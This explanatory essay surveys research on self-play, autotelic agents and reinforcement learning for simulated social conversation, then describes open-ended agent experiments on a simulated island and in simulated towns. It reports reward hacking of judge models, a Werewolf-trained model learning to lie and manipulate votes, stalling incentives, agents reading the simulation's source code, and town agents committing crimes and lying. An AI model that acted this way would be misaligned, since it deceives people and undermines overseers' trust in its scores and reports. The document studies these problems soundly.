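In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team enlarged XLand to more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many have hidden rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, and a purple cube appear. The agent gets several attempts at each task and remembers earlier ones. After training, it could work out new tasks within minutes without changing its weights, about as fast as trained human players. But Hughes and colleagues estimate that it stopped acquiring surprising new abilities after about a month of training, because the variety of tasks and the size of its network were limited.

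### Goals the agent sets for itself

An agent that invents its own goals doesn't need an opponent or a task generator to give it new challenges. In 2011, Schmidhuber, who proposed the early curiosity rewards, described such a system, called PowerPlay. It searches for the simplest problem it can't yet solve, along with a change to itself that would let it solve that problem without losing any earlier ability. Later researchers, including Cédric Colas and Oudeyer, called agents that set and pursue their own goals autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

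An autotelic agent still needs a way to tell when it has succeeded. A robot whose goal is to put a cup on a shelf must be able to recognise a cup on a shelf, and a robot whose goal is to cheer someone up must be able to recognise that the person feels better. If its test for success is wrong, it will practise the wrong thing, much as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent learned to walk in loops when its internal model of the caregiver was poor.

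Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to set goals in the video game *Minecraft*. GPT-4 proposed a next task, such as making a stone pickaxe, based on what the character was carrying and what was nearby, then wrote a program to carry it out. A second copy of the model judged whether the program had worked, and if so, Voyager saved it in a library for later use, without any change to GPT-4's weights. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents of its kind, and in a new world it could use its library to complete tasks that the others struggled with. The agents on the island that Cloos and colleagues studied also set their own goals, but no program scored their attempts.

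### Language models that make their own exercises

Since 2025, researchers have used similar methods to train language models' weights. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them. The solver has to predict a short program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check the answers, so the method needs no human-written problems. The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The puzzle-setter earns 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always fails. A puzzle the solver gets right 10% of the time earns the setter 0.9, and one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. Ranking by p(1 − p) would instead put the second puzzle higher.

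Training on these puzzles raised the average score of a seven-billion-weight coding model on mathematics tests by 15.2 percentage points, even though the puzzles were about code. But the model had already learned from a large amount of human writing. The method also requires a computer to check every answer, which is much harder for a question such as how to make up with a friend after an argument.

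SPIRAL, developed by Bo Liu and colleagues in 2025, trains a language model by having it play simple games against itself and learn from who won. The games include noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a trading game. Training on the poker game alone improved a four-billion-parameter model's results by 8.6% on mathematics and 8.4% on general reasoning. This model did better than one trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. The improvement may come from habits such as working through cases and calculating expected value, which are useful in both poker and algebra. The tests measured reasoning, so they don't show whether the model became better to interact with. Training through open-ended conversation uses a judge model instead of game rules to score the results, which creates different problems.

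POET and XLand were limited by a fixed set of building blocks, and generated 3D worlds could remove that limit. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues suggested combining learned reward models with video models that respond to actions, to create tasks far more varied than programmers could write. Google DeepMind took steps in this direction in 2025 with Genie 3 and SIMA 2. Genie 3 generates a world from a written description and updates the picture 24 times a second as someone moves around in it. SIMA 2 is an agent that first trained on recordings of people playing video games, then practised by itself, including in worlds made by Genie. One Gemini model proposed the tasks, and another estimated how well the agent had done.

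When DeepMind announced Genie 3, its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and the company listed interactions among several independent characters as an unsolved problem. This is a serious limitation for a simulated childhood, in which a brother has to remember the next day who took his toast. Rewards are also less certain in a generated world, because a model has to judge from the picture whether the agent succeeded, whereas the hide-and-seek software could calculate whether a seeker could see a hider. The agent can therefore learn to get a favorable judgment without succeeding at the task.

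### What competition teaches

Competition rewards an agent for predicting and countering what its opponents do. In hide-and-seek, the hiders had to plan for seekers using ramps, and the seekers had to find ways round a locked shelter. These skills are social because they depend on others' behaviour, but they can also be used to harm others. Every point for one team was a point lost by the other, so no agent had a reason to help an opponent or tell it the truth. Agents cooperated with their teammates because they shared a reward.

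The opponents also couldn't leave, so the hiders would play the next game even if a seeker had won every one before it. A young rat that always wins, by contrast, may lose its playmate, so it has to notice when the other rat has had enough. Nothing in the training taught the agents to make a game enjoyable, apologise for a rough move or let a weaker player have a turn.

XLand mixed competition with cooperation, and the results were less one-sided. Stooke and colleagues tested agents from different points in training in a game where each player could cooperate or try to dominate. Agents became more cooperative over training when they played copies of themselves, but they tended to dominate players from early in training. They also learned to avoid conflict: when either of two spheres would do, they chose the one the other player didn't need. These habits may make practical sense, since cooperation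 works only with a capable partner and fighting over a sphere wastes time. But cooperating with equals while dominating weaker players would be worrying in an agent meant to look after others less capable than itself.

The same agent failed a task that most small children could manage. It would have earned points by leading another player onto a red floor, but it never did, even though that player was programmed to follow it. The agent couldn't see the other player's goal, so it would have had to move around, notice that it was being followed, and use this to lead the player there. When it was stuck, the agent experimented with cubes and slabs, but not with the other player.

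## How are language models trained through simulated conversation?

Developers have a language model play characters in made-up conversations, score how well each character did, and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A pretrained model can already ask, offer and apologise, so it doesn't have to discover how by moving objects such as cubes. Whether an apology was welcome can't be settled by calculation, so most of these methods have a judge model read and score the conversation.

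### Two characters and an antique chair

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulated environment that most of this research uses. It has 90 situations and 40 characters, whose profiles each give an occupation, a personality, moral values and a secret. In one situation, somebody is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, but neither can see the other's goal. How much of each other's profile they can see depends on their relationship. Friends can see everything except the secret, while strangers can see nothing.

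The characters take turns, with a limit of 20 turns. A character can speak, make a gesture, do something physical such as playing music, stay silent, or leave and end the conversation. The judge then scores each character on seven criteria.

| Criterion | Range | Question about the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Did she get the chair for $80? |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Did she behave naturally and in character? |
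| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did she learn something new and important? |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Did she give her secret away? |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did she break a law or a social norm? |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Do the two get on better or worse than before? |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Did she gain or lose by the deal? |

The overall score is the average of the seven scores, so it can range from about −4.3 to 5.7. An agent can't earn points for keeping secrets or following social rules because Zhou and colleagues treat both as minimum requirements.

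SOTOPIA began as a test. On its 14 hardest situations, GPT-4 reached its goals significantly less often than people did. Other researchers soon used the judge's scores to train models.

### Copying the best conversations

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in two steps. First, GPT-4 invented 100 new situations and played both characters in each one ten times, with a different pair of characters each time. GPT-4 rated how far each character had reached its goal, and Mistral learned to imitate the successful characters. Second, Mistral talked to itself, GPT-4 rated those conversations too, and Mistral trained on its own best performances.

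With GPT-3.5 as the partner and GPT-4 as the judge, Mistral's average goal score rose from 5.07 to 7.27 after the first step and to 7.62 after the second, matching GPT-4's score. Without GPT-4's conversations to copy, Mistral scored only 5.83 after the second step.

Human raters scored the trained Mistral model lower than GPT-4 did. On the 14 hardest situations, GPT-4 gave Mistral 5.71 and itself 5.89, while people gave them 4.29 and 5.25. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 therefore overrated Mistral by 1.42 points and itself by only 0.64, and its overrating of Mistral grew as training went on. This is what would happen if Mistral were partly learning to produce responses that GPT-4 scores highly. But human raters also scored the trained model about 2 points higher than the untrained one on both believability and relationships, which the training hadn't rewarded.

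### Which remark earned the score?

A successful conversation can contain a clumsy remark, and a model that copies the whole conversation learns the clumsy remark too. Working out which actions deserve the credit for a result is called the credit-assignment problem. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, illustrate it with a short negotiation. Mia wants to finish a level of her video game, and Benjamin wants her help with a speech. Mia makes four remarks:

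1. She says that she really needs to win this game.
2. She promises to help with the speech in return.
3. She offers to finish in five minutes and to write a detailed outline.
4. She says "Great, let's get started."

Suppose Benjamin agrees and Mia scores 8 out of 10. The simplest method gives all four remarks a reward of 8, so "let's get started" gets the same reward as the offer that persuaded Benjamin. Discounting makes this worse because it gives earlier remarks less. If the reward shrinks by a tenth with each earlier turn, the last remark gets 8, the detailed offer 7.2, the first offer 6.48 and the opening 5.83.

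Sotopia-RL, which Haofei Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, asks a language model to read the finished conversation and estimate how much each remark contributed:

r = G × A

where G is the score for the conversation and A is the remark's contribution, from 0 to 1. If the estimates for Mia are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, her remarks earn 0.8, 4, 7.2 and 1.6. The method does this for several criteria and combines the results. A reward model then learns to predict these scores, so that it can score new remarks during training without waiting for the conversation to end.

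Feng and colleagues object that the estimates are not guaranteed to be fair. The estimates are also based on what already happened, although a good remark may matter mostly for what it makes possible later. SAVOIR instead removes some of Mia's remarks and simulates how the conversation would continue. The expected score is 5 with none of her remarks, 7.5 with only the detailed offer, 6.8 with only the other three, and 8 with all four. The detailed offer therefore adds 2.5 by itself but only 1.2 to the other three.

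To settle on one number, SAVOIR uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of remarks, S is any set of them that leaves out remark i, |S| is the size of that set, and v is the expected score. φᵢ is the average amount remark i adds to the expected score, taken over every order in which the remarks could be added. Mia's four remarks get 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the full gain of 3 points. SAVOIR then rescales the values so that her best remark gets 10 and her worst gets 0. A drawback is that the best remark in a hopeless conversation would also get 10 under the same rescaling.

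The number of possible sets grows from 16 with four remarks to 1,024 with ten, so the method tries at most 200 sets and simulates two continuations for each. On the hardest situations, with GPT-4o as the partner, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way got a goal score of 7.18, compared with 6.68 for Sotopia-RL. Five expert raters also rated its replies as more strategic, with an average of 4.06 out of 5 compared with 3.41.

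### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang et al., February 2026) presented OMAR, a method that assigns credit during training rather than scoring remarks beforehand. In each round, the model speaks for all the characters at once, and their remarks go into a shared record that they read before the next round. The method also works for group conversations because it allows more than two characters and lets characters drop out.

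A second network, the value network, forecasts the final score from the conversation so far. Suppose it forecasts 5 for Mia before she speaks, 5 after her opening, 6 after her first offer and 7.5 after the detailed one, and she finally gets 8. Her four remarks changed the forecast by 0, 1, 1.5 and 0.5. Each remark's advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected, combines its own change with a shrinking share of later ones:

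A = δ₁ + 0.9δ₂ + 0.9²δ₃ + …

where δ₁ is the change from the remark itself, δ₂ is the change from the next one, and so on. The closing remark gets 0.5 and the detailed offer gets 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.95. The first offer gets 2.76. Even the opening gets 2.48, because it may have prepared the way for the rest.

Training has to raise or lower the probability of each token the model writes, but treating the conversation as one long string of tokens makes the advantages very noisy. OMAR therefore first calculates an advantage for each turn, then uses it as a reward at the end of that turn to calculate advantages for the tokens inside it. If a character speaks five times and uses 60 tokens each time, credit for the result passes back over five turns and then at most 60 tokens within each, instead of 300 tokens.

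Jiang and colleagues trained the model in one pass through their roughly 3,200 starting situations, with up to five turns for each character. To measure progress, they had the trained model hold 100 conversations with the original Qwen model, since a better buyer in training faced an equally improved seller and the scores might not rise. GPT-5-Chat evaluated these conversations. It is closely related to GPT-5, which had supplied the rewards.

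The trained model did moderately better on the criteria it had been trained on. It improved more on five others not used in training, including persuasion and empathy, and most of all on seeking compromise. Although it was trained to pursue its own goal, the scoring made compromise worthwhile. If the buyer insists on $80 and the seller on $90, there is no sale, but if they settle on $85, the judge can give both partial credit and their relationship doesn't suffer.

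Some of the examples Jiang and colleagues chose are less impressive than the scores. One character wants fried chicken while his friend is trying to eat healthily, so he suggests chicken tonight and promises a salad bar tomorrow. The simulation doesn't continue to the next day, so he gets credit for the promise without having to keep it. In an example of empathy, Amara has hurt Mia in an argument and wants to repair the relationship. She thanks Mia for the reminder to be more mindful of her own "emotional undercurrents" but doesn't apologize.

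### Learning to lie in Werewolf

Jiang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with four billion weights, to play Werewolf. In this party game, a few players are secretly werewolves and know each other. The rest are villagers, some with special powers, who don't know anyone else's role. The players talk and then vote somebody out. The werewolves win if they come to equal or outnumber the villagers. Everyone on the winning side earned 1 point and the losers earned nothing, with a quarter taken off for players voted out early. As in SPIRAL, the reward came from the game's result, so no judge had to assess the players.

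The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played them. The model learned to turn votes against innocent players and to hide its identity, for example by claiming to be the Seer, a villager with a special power. Surviving werewolves concealed their identity in 59% of interactions and manipulated votes in 43%, compared with 35% and 26% for werewolves who were voted out. Villagers who survived were better at recognising deception than those who did not (51% compared with 34%). Because these figures compare survivors with eliminated players, they link deception to survival but don't measure how much training increased deception.

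Lying is allowed in Werewolf, and playing a werewolf well requires it. The result is still relevant to a simulated childhood, because the model learned to lie from a reward for winning, without being rewarded for lying directly. The same would probably happen in any game where a lie helps and has no bad consequences later.

The models also learned to repeat the game's instructions, copy other players and mix languages, because they could still be rewarded for it. One side always wins at Werewolf, so a player who talks nonsense is rewarded whenever its side happens to win. Jiang and colleagues used three safeguards. They first trained the model on good examples, such as games played by human experts. During reinforcement learning, GPT-5 checked whether each remark was natural, showed some reasoning, followed the format and avoided the faults above. If a remark failed, the player got no reward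 for that turn, even if its side won. GPT-5 didn't check for honesty, so a fluent lie could pass. The researchers also stopped training when too many remarks failed or the model's choice of words became increasingly random. Without these safeguards, training easily collapsed into reward hacking and produced little of value.

### Scoring each remark as it is made

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, give the model a score after every remark as well as at the end. A language model writes two to four pass-or-fail questions for each of six qualities: progress towards the goal, strategy, sensitivity to the other person, staying in character, coherence and the quality of the remark itself. The questions are specific to the moment. When Mia makes her detailed offer, one might ask whether she has said when she will start helping. The score for each quality, rᵢ, is the share of its questions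 that the remark passes, and the process reward is

P = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆

The weights, w, add up to 1 and change with the stage of the conversation. Coherence, character and rapport count most at the beginning, and progress and strategy count most in the middle. Near the end, the weights balance completing the task against maintaining the relationship. The language model classifies the stage, so a conversation that reaches agreement quickly can enter the last stage early.

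Every remark earns a reward of 0.3P, and the last also earns a reward for the outcome. Suppose the weights for Mia's detailed offer are 0.3, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the offer passes everything except half the questions on sensitivity and half on quality. Then P is 0.875 and the remark earns about 0.26.

The formula may encourage some stalling. The discount rate is 0.95, and a conversation can end as soon as the character reaches its goal. If success is worth 1, agreeing now with a remark like Mia's is worth 1.26. Making another such remark first and agreeing on the next turn is worth 0.26 + 0.95 × 1.26 = 1.46. The questions about quality are supposed to penalise needless stalling, but a remark would have to fail about four fifths of its weighted questions before delaying was worth less than agreeing now.

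Wang, Wang and colleagues trained four small models and tested each with four partners on four sets of situations. Goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points, but the gains varied widely. On AgentSense, a test with situations drawn from film and television scripts, the weakest model's success rate rose from 46.3% to 68.1%, while the strongest model's rose from 86.0% to 87.2%. Two of the four sets use a score from 0 to 10 rather than a success rate, so the researchers multiplied those gains by ten to include them in the average.

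Most of the improvement depended on the process rewards. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, one model reached its goal in 52.5% of conversations before training and 63.3% afterward. When the researchers rewarded only the outcome, it reached its goal in 53.2%. OMAR did learn from final scores, but its filter also gave some feedback on each remark.

The learning rule also mattered. With the same rewards, GRPO, a common alternative, reached 53.4%. GRPO compares each conversation with the average of a group instead of forecasting its result from what the characters have said so far. After five turns, one conversation may be close to agreement while another has turned into a quarrel, so the group average predicts neither result well.

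### Planning first and saying less

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) splits each turn into two steps. The model first thinks about the situation and writes a short strategy, then writes a reply from that strategy without rereading its earlier thoughts. One set of rewards covers the strategy, including a prediction of how both characters would behave if the model followed it.

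For the reply, the method generates several candidates, and a judge estimates how far each would advance the goal. The same gain earns a larger reward when the goal score is already high, so moving from 8 to 9 earns 0.75, while moving from 2 to 3 earns 0.56. The judge may score nearly identical conversations differently, so a small difference between candidates' scores could easily be noise. When the scores are close, the method instead rewards replies for following the strategy. It also reduces the reward for replies that repeat phrases from the character's previous turn.

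A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way got a goal score of 8.78 in SOTOPIA, compared with 8.19 for GPT-4o. Imitation alone had brought it to 8.27. Adding reinforcement learning on only the strategies raised the score to 8.63, while adding it on only the replies raised it to 8.48, so choosing a strategy seems to have mattered more than phrasing the reply.

A talkative agent can reach its goal and still waste the other person's time. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (September 2026), Gong, Xu and colleagues trained a model to make more progress toward its goal with each token. After the model writes a remark, a larger model suggests two alternatives. One says the same thing more briefly, and the other may try a different approach. A simulated partner replies once to each version. The method then measures how much each exchange raised the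 probability that the smaller model gives to the text of its own goal, and divides this by the length of the remark in tokens. A gain of 0.5 from 20 tokens therefore scores higher than a gain of 0.6 from 30. The larger model uses the highest-scoring version to assess the original remark token by token, and the smaller model learns from that assessment.

The average goal score rose from 4.33 to 5.61, while tokens per conversation fell from 300 to 281 and the number of turns rose slightly. A model trained with Sotopia-RL used 1,104 tokens in the same test and scored 4.79. The most efficient model did not score highest on relationships, where it got 0.82 and another method got 1.49. Gong and colleagues point out that their measure covers only the next reply, so it can favour a brief promise that gets a friendly answer but leaves unclear what the two speakers have agreed.

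### What does a higher score mean?

Language models used as judges agree with people more on some measures than on others. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of 200 SOTOPIA conversations with people's ratings. GPT-4 was most useful for judging goals, money and relationships. Its ratings had a correlation with people's of only 0.22 for keeping secrets and 0.33 for gaining knowledge. A conference poster for *SOTOPIA* by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues adds that GPT-4 did significantly worse when people played the characters it was judging. A judge that works well on language models may therefore be less reliable at judging how real people behave.

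Newer judges seem to do better. Three people checked 100 SocialRL conversations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the judge's on goals and 0.95 on relationships. This suggests the judge can tell which conversations went better, but correlation ignores any constant difference, so a judge that gave every conversation a point too many could still have a correlation of 1. The problem in SOTOPIA-π was of this kind, because the judge gave scores that were too high to models trained on its scores.

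Strict judging can also produce odd scores. SocialRL's judge counts a goal as achieved only if it can quote the other character agreeing. In one scenario, Ethan has to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without upsetting him. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin himself suggests a one-minute limit, and Ethan scores 0. When the trained model plays Ethan, he suggests a timer, the two settle on ninety seconds, and he scores 1. Benjamin's feelings towards Ethan improve equally in both conversations. Training clearly made Ethan take the initiative, but it's less clear whether it made the game faster.

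Scores from different papers can't be compared directly. On SOTOPIA's 14 hardest situations, Sotopia-RL scores 7.17 for goal completion in Wang, Chong and colleagues' results, 6.68 in Feng and colleagues' and 3.00 in Gong and colleagues'. The studies differ in their judges, partners or training runs. Gong and colleagues also gave identical conversations to three judges, which scored their model's goal completion at 5.61, 5.25 and 4.19. All three ranked it first among the four methods compared, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. Many methods have also been tested in only one way. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) names three earlier studies that relied entirely on SOTOPIA and its hard subset.

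The choice of partner matters as much as the choice of judge. SAVOIR's goal score was 17.8% lower with Gemini 3 Pro as the partner than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In SocialRL's hardest situations, training lowered the goal scores of two of the four models when they talked to GPT-5.5. Qwen3-8B fell from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma from 7.05 to 6.22, although both got on better with their partner than before. These results fit one of the weaknesses that Wang, Wang and colleagues list for their method, which is that the model gives way too easily. They suggest setting a minimum that the model must not concede.

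People have mostly evaluated these trained models by reading their conversations afterwards. A reader can tell that a reply is polite or clever, but isn't affected by the deal the model reaches. El and Zou showed their trained model's sales pitches to real people, who preferred them slightly more than half the time, but this tested pitches rather than conversations. Gong and colleagues warn that simulated results offer no assurance about using such a model with people.

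### When the goal is to persuade

A goal score can reward manipulation, because many SOTOPIA goals consist of changing somebody's mind. In one situation, Sam has to convince Mia to join a trip that she has already declined. The goal-completion score depends on whether she agrees, regardless of why. Wang, Chong and colleagues recognise that socially skilled models could be used to manipulate people, and say that they rewarded completing tasks instead of influencing others, but Sam's task is to influence Mia.

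The other criteria give some protection. If Sam bullies Mia into coming, he should lose points for damaging their relationship and for breaking social rules. This works only if the judge notices. If Sam deceives Mia skilfully, she will still be pleased with him when the conversation ends, and will find out the truth only after the scoring is over.

In an example from SAVOIR, Noah is selling a dresser, and the buyer mentions a missing handle that he read about in the advertisement. Noah admits the fault and adds that he still has the handle, and the reward model scores this highly. The example shows honesty being rewarded, but Noah had no chance to hide the fault. In a harder test, the dresser would have a fault that only Noah knew about, and the two would meet again after the buyer had taken it home.

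Every reward in these methods is extrinsic. Researchers or language models write the characters' goals, and a judge, a filter or the rules of a game decide what earns points. Even SOTOPIA's score for knowledge, which Zhou and colleagues based on human curiosity, comes from a judge reading the conversation, whereas a curiosity reward would depend on whether the model's own predictions improved. Gong and colleagues use the model's own probabilities, but only to measure progress towards an assigned goal. Once the buyer has her chair for $80, she has little reason to keep talking to the seller unless it would earn her more points.

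## What do language-model agents do when they are given no task?

Language-model agents stay active even when they have no goal and no judge. On the simulated island that Cloos and colleagues built at MIT, agents stacked towers, drew pictures with blocks and made up games. In simulated towns, agents passed laws, wrote blogs and sometimes set buildings on fire. Their behavior depended heavily on the underlying model and on how the researchers worded the instructions.

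### Thirty hours alone on an island

The island has flat-topped hills, including the Peak and the taller Spire, and holds twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Extra cubes appear when the rock hits something hard enough, but the agents have to discover this themselves. Each agent reads a list of every object's position, size and colour, with no pictures, and acts through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. In the main experiment, thirteen agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours on their own copy of the island.

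Cloos and colleagues reset the session every hour because agents that ran for longer became less active and often fell into idle loops. Each session started with the message "Begin". When an agent ended its turn, the software prompted it to carry on with whatever it liked. Five minutes before the reset, the software prompted the agent to update its notes.

The thirteen agents started out identical but spent their time very differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, one in its second hour and another only in its thirtieth. Four built a tower at least ten blocks high. The agent that went bowling also spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes. After throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of blocks as a memorial. A later reset brought the ring back, and the agent laid it on a ridge as a basketball hoop. Another agent made a different figure on the ground every hour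 for 25 hours, such as a butterfly, an hourglass or a sailboat, and checked its list of earlier figures before choosing the next. Some agents rested, answering the automatic message with a single full stop.

Agents also ran experiments. One noticed that a block it threw during a jump flew unusually high. A gentle throw from the ground peaked at about 8.8 units, while the same throw on the way up peaked at about 25.6, well above the top of the 20-unit Spire. The agent guessed that the block inherited the agent's speed, so a throw on the way down should peak lower than one from the ground. It tried this, and the block reached only 8.1. Six agents discovered the jumping throw, which the island's designers didn't know was possible. A coding model had added the effect without being asked when it wrote the simulation's code.

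One agent, however, mistakenly concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because its shape was more aerodynamic, although the simulation contains no air.

### Does this count as play?

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, which they took from writers on human and animal play, including Burghardt.

| Sign of play | Example from the island |
|---|---|
| The agent makes up its own rules | It hops round a ring of eight blocks without touching the ground |
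| It returns to an activity in a new form | It adds objects, heights and timing rules to a game of catch until the game becomes juggling |
| It treats things as something else | It builds a clock face out of blocks and stands on it as the hour hand |
| It pursues goals for their own sake and can drop or change them | It cancels its own juggling record |

One agent tried to juggle two blocks. When its program reported ten successful rounds, the agent noted its triumph and built a "Juggler's Monument" from four blocks around a tower. It then tried fifty rounds, and the program reported that all fifty had succeeded in 2.4 seconds. But a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed this and worked out that it had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It cancelled its record and started again under stricter rules, although nobody was keeping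 score and there was no penalty for a false record.

The hopping game resembles what Chu and Schulz saw in children who took the spiral path to a box of stickers. The agent could have walked round the blocks, but it took a harder route and then followed its own rule.

To compare models, Cloos and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5, find episodes of play and rate each sign of play from 0 to 100. The judge had examples of human play for comparison, such as sitting in a cardboard box and rowing with a stick, which rated 50 for make-believe. Only actions on the island could raise a score, so an agent couldn't raise its score just by writing that it was playing. The judge did use the agents' words to interpret their actions, since it would otherwise be hard to tell that a ring lying on a ridge was meant to be a basketball hoop. Over ten hours, agents running on Opus 4.7 scored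 about five times as high on every sign as agents running on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. These totals add up the scores of all episodes, so a busier agent can outscore one that plays less often but more inventively.

The behaviour fits some of Burghardt's criteria well. It served no practical purpose on the island, and the agents repeated activities without doing them the same way each time. It is less clear whether the behaviour was voluntary, because an agent that did nothing received another message asking it to continue. However, the message left the choice of activity open, and bowling is not an obvious way to comply with it. The behaviour can reasonably be called play if the word describes only what an agent does. Cloos and colleagues make no claim about whether the agents enjoyed it.

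### Learning by taking notes

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving each one a goal and one hour on a new island. They compared the results with those of thirteen newcomers, whose note files contained only the original templates. Both groups used the same model weights, so the experienced agents' advantage had to come from their notes.

| Goal | After thirty hours | Newcomers |
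|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar | Similar |

Twelve cubes are enough for two five-block towers, so an agent that wants a third has to make more cubes with the rock. Almost all the experienced agents had this technique in their notes, but a newcomer could also find it within the hour. One newcomer finished two towers, declared that this was the maximum and went exploring. After carrying the rock down from a hill, it noticed an extra cube, then threw the rock repeatedly until it had enough cubes for five towers. Cloos and colleagues suggest that the skills needed for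 a tall tower may be equally quick to learn, which would explain why experience made no difference there.

The researchers then edited the notes of three agents and ran each agent five times on every goal, with and without the edit. Erasing all mention of the rock technique cut one agent's average from six towers to two and left its other scores unchanged. Another agent, without its notes on the jumping throw, took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. The same edit helped it put more objects on the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable.

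The third agent's notes wrongly claimed that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. The agent built significantly taller towers after this false belief was erased. Another agent had written that jumping was useless and climbing was "a dead end". It never stepped onto a hill in its thirty hours or in the tests, although other agents regularly climbed by jumping. A mistake like this can last because the agent has no reason to try the action that would disprove it.

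The edits are strong evidence that the agents learned from what they wrote. They don't settle Byrnes's argument with his critics about how much a model can learn from notes. Byrnes's example was a whole field of mathematics, whereas a pretrained model already understands throwing and stacking and needed only a few facts about how they work on this island. The experiment also doesn't show that play teaches better than work, because Cloos and colleagues compared thirty hours of free activity with no experience. A group that had spent thirty hours on assigned building tasks might have done better than the group that played.

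### Where the playfulness came from

A file in each agent's workspace described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. This description does not fully explain the games. Five more agents ran on Opus 4.7 without the file and with much shorter instructions, and the range of their activities was not clearly different.

Even these five had some guidance. The template for their notes includes advice to mark untested ideas as hypotheses and to write down what would confirm or refute them. An agent that follows this advice will eventually run something like an experiment.

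The choice of model made a larger difference. Five agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all with the file about curiosity. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. Each model came with its own company's coding assistant, which could partly explain the difference.

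Some part of Anthropic's training therefore seems to have made Opus 4.7 more inclined to play. All three models had learned from human writing, which often mentions basketball, monuments and wishing wells. Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents can't just have been replaying memorised examples, because the island was new to them and what they learned there improved their later performance. This argument is convincing for the agents' techniques, since no book describes a route up the Spire, but less so for their motive to play. Byrnes thought that an AI would need a built-in play drive, but imitating people who have one may have been enough to make these agents play.

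The agents were also alone. They had no one to take turns with, and no one to object if they changed a game's rules halfway through, so the island provides no evidence about social competence. In early runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from each other, some came across parallel runs and started interacting with them. Others read the simulation's source code or inferred from the names of surrounding folders that they were in an experiment.

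### Ten residents in a town

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, trace simulated societies of language-model agents back to Generative Agents, a 2023 project by Joon Sung Park and others at Stanford. Its characters lived in a town called Smallville. Each had a written record of its experiences, ranked by the software for importance, and regularly drew broader conclusions from them. The simulations covered one to seven days of town life. In 2024 the company Altera put up to about 1,000 agents into *Minecraft* for Project Sid. In four hours of play, agents took up specialised jobs and spread a religion. Cloos and colleagues point out that Park's characters began with identities and memories, and that Altera's agents had personality traits and goals for their community, so neither group started from nothing.

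Emergence World, from the company Emergence AI, ran for much longer. Akkil and colleagues set up five copies of a town with ten agents each and planned to run each copy for 15 days. The towns had more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and used real New York weather and news. Agents could take over 120 actions, from writing a blog to punching someone, and could change the town's constitution if 70% agreed. They constantly lost energy, had to spend credits to recharge, and died if their energy ran out.

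All five towns had the same rules and the same ten roles, such as explorer, scientist and conflict mediator, and differed only in their models. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The table combines the paper's results with the crime totals from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account of the study. It counts punches, thefts and arson as crimes, and includes only lies that the researchers could confirm from the town's records.

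| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 352 | 12 | 15 |

The Grok agents all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly ever broke the law, but they didn't do what was needed to survive and died within a week. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of those votes were in favour, which Akkil and colleagues classify as rubber-stamping.

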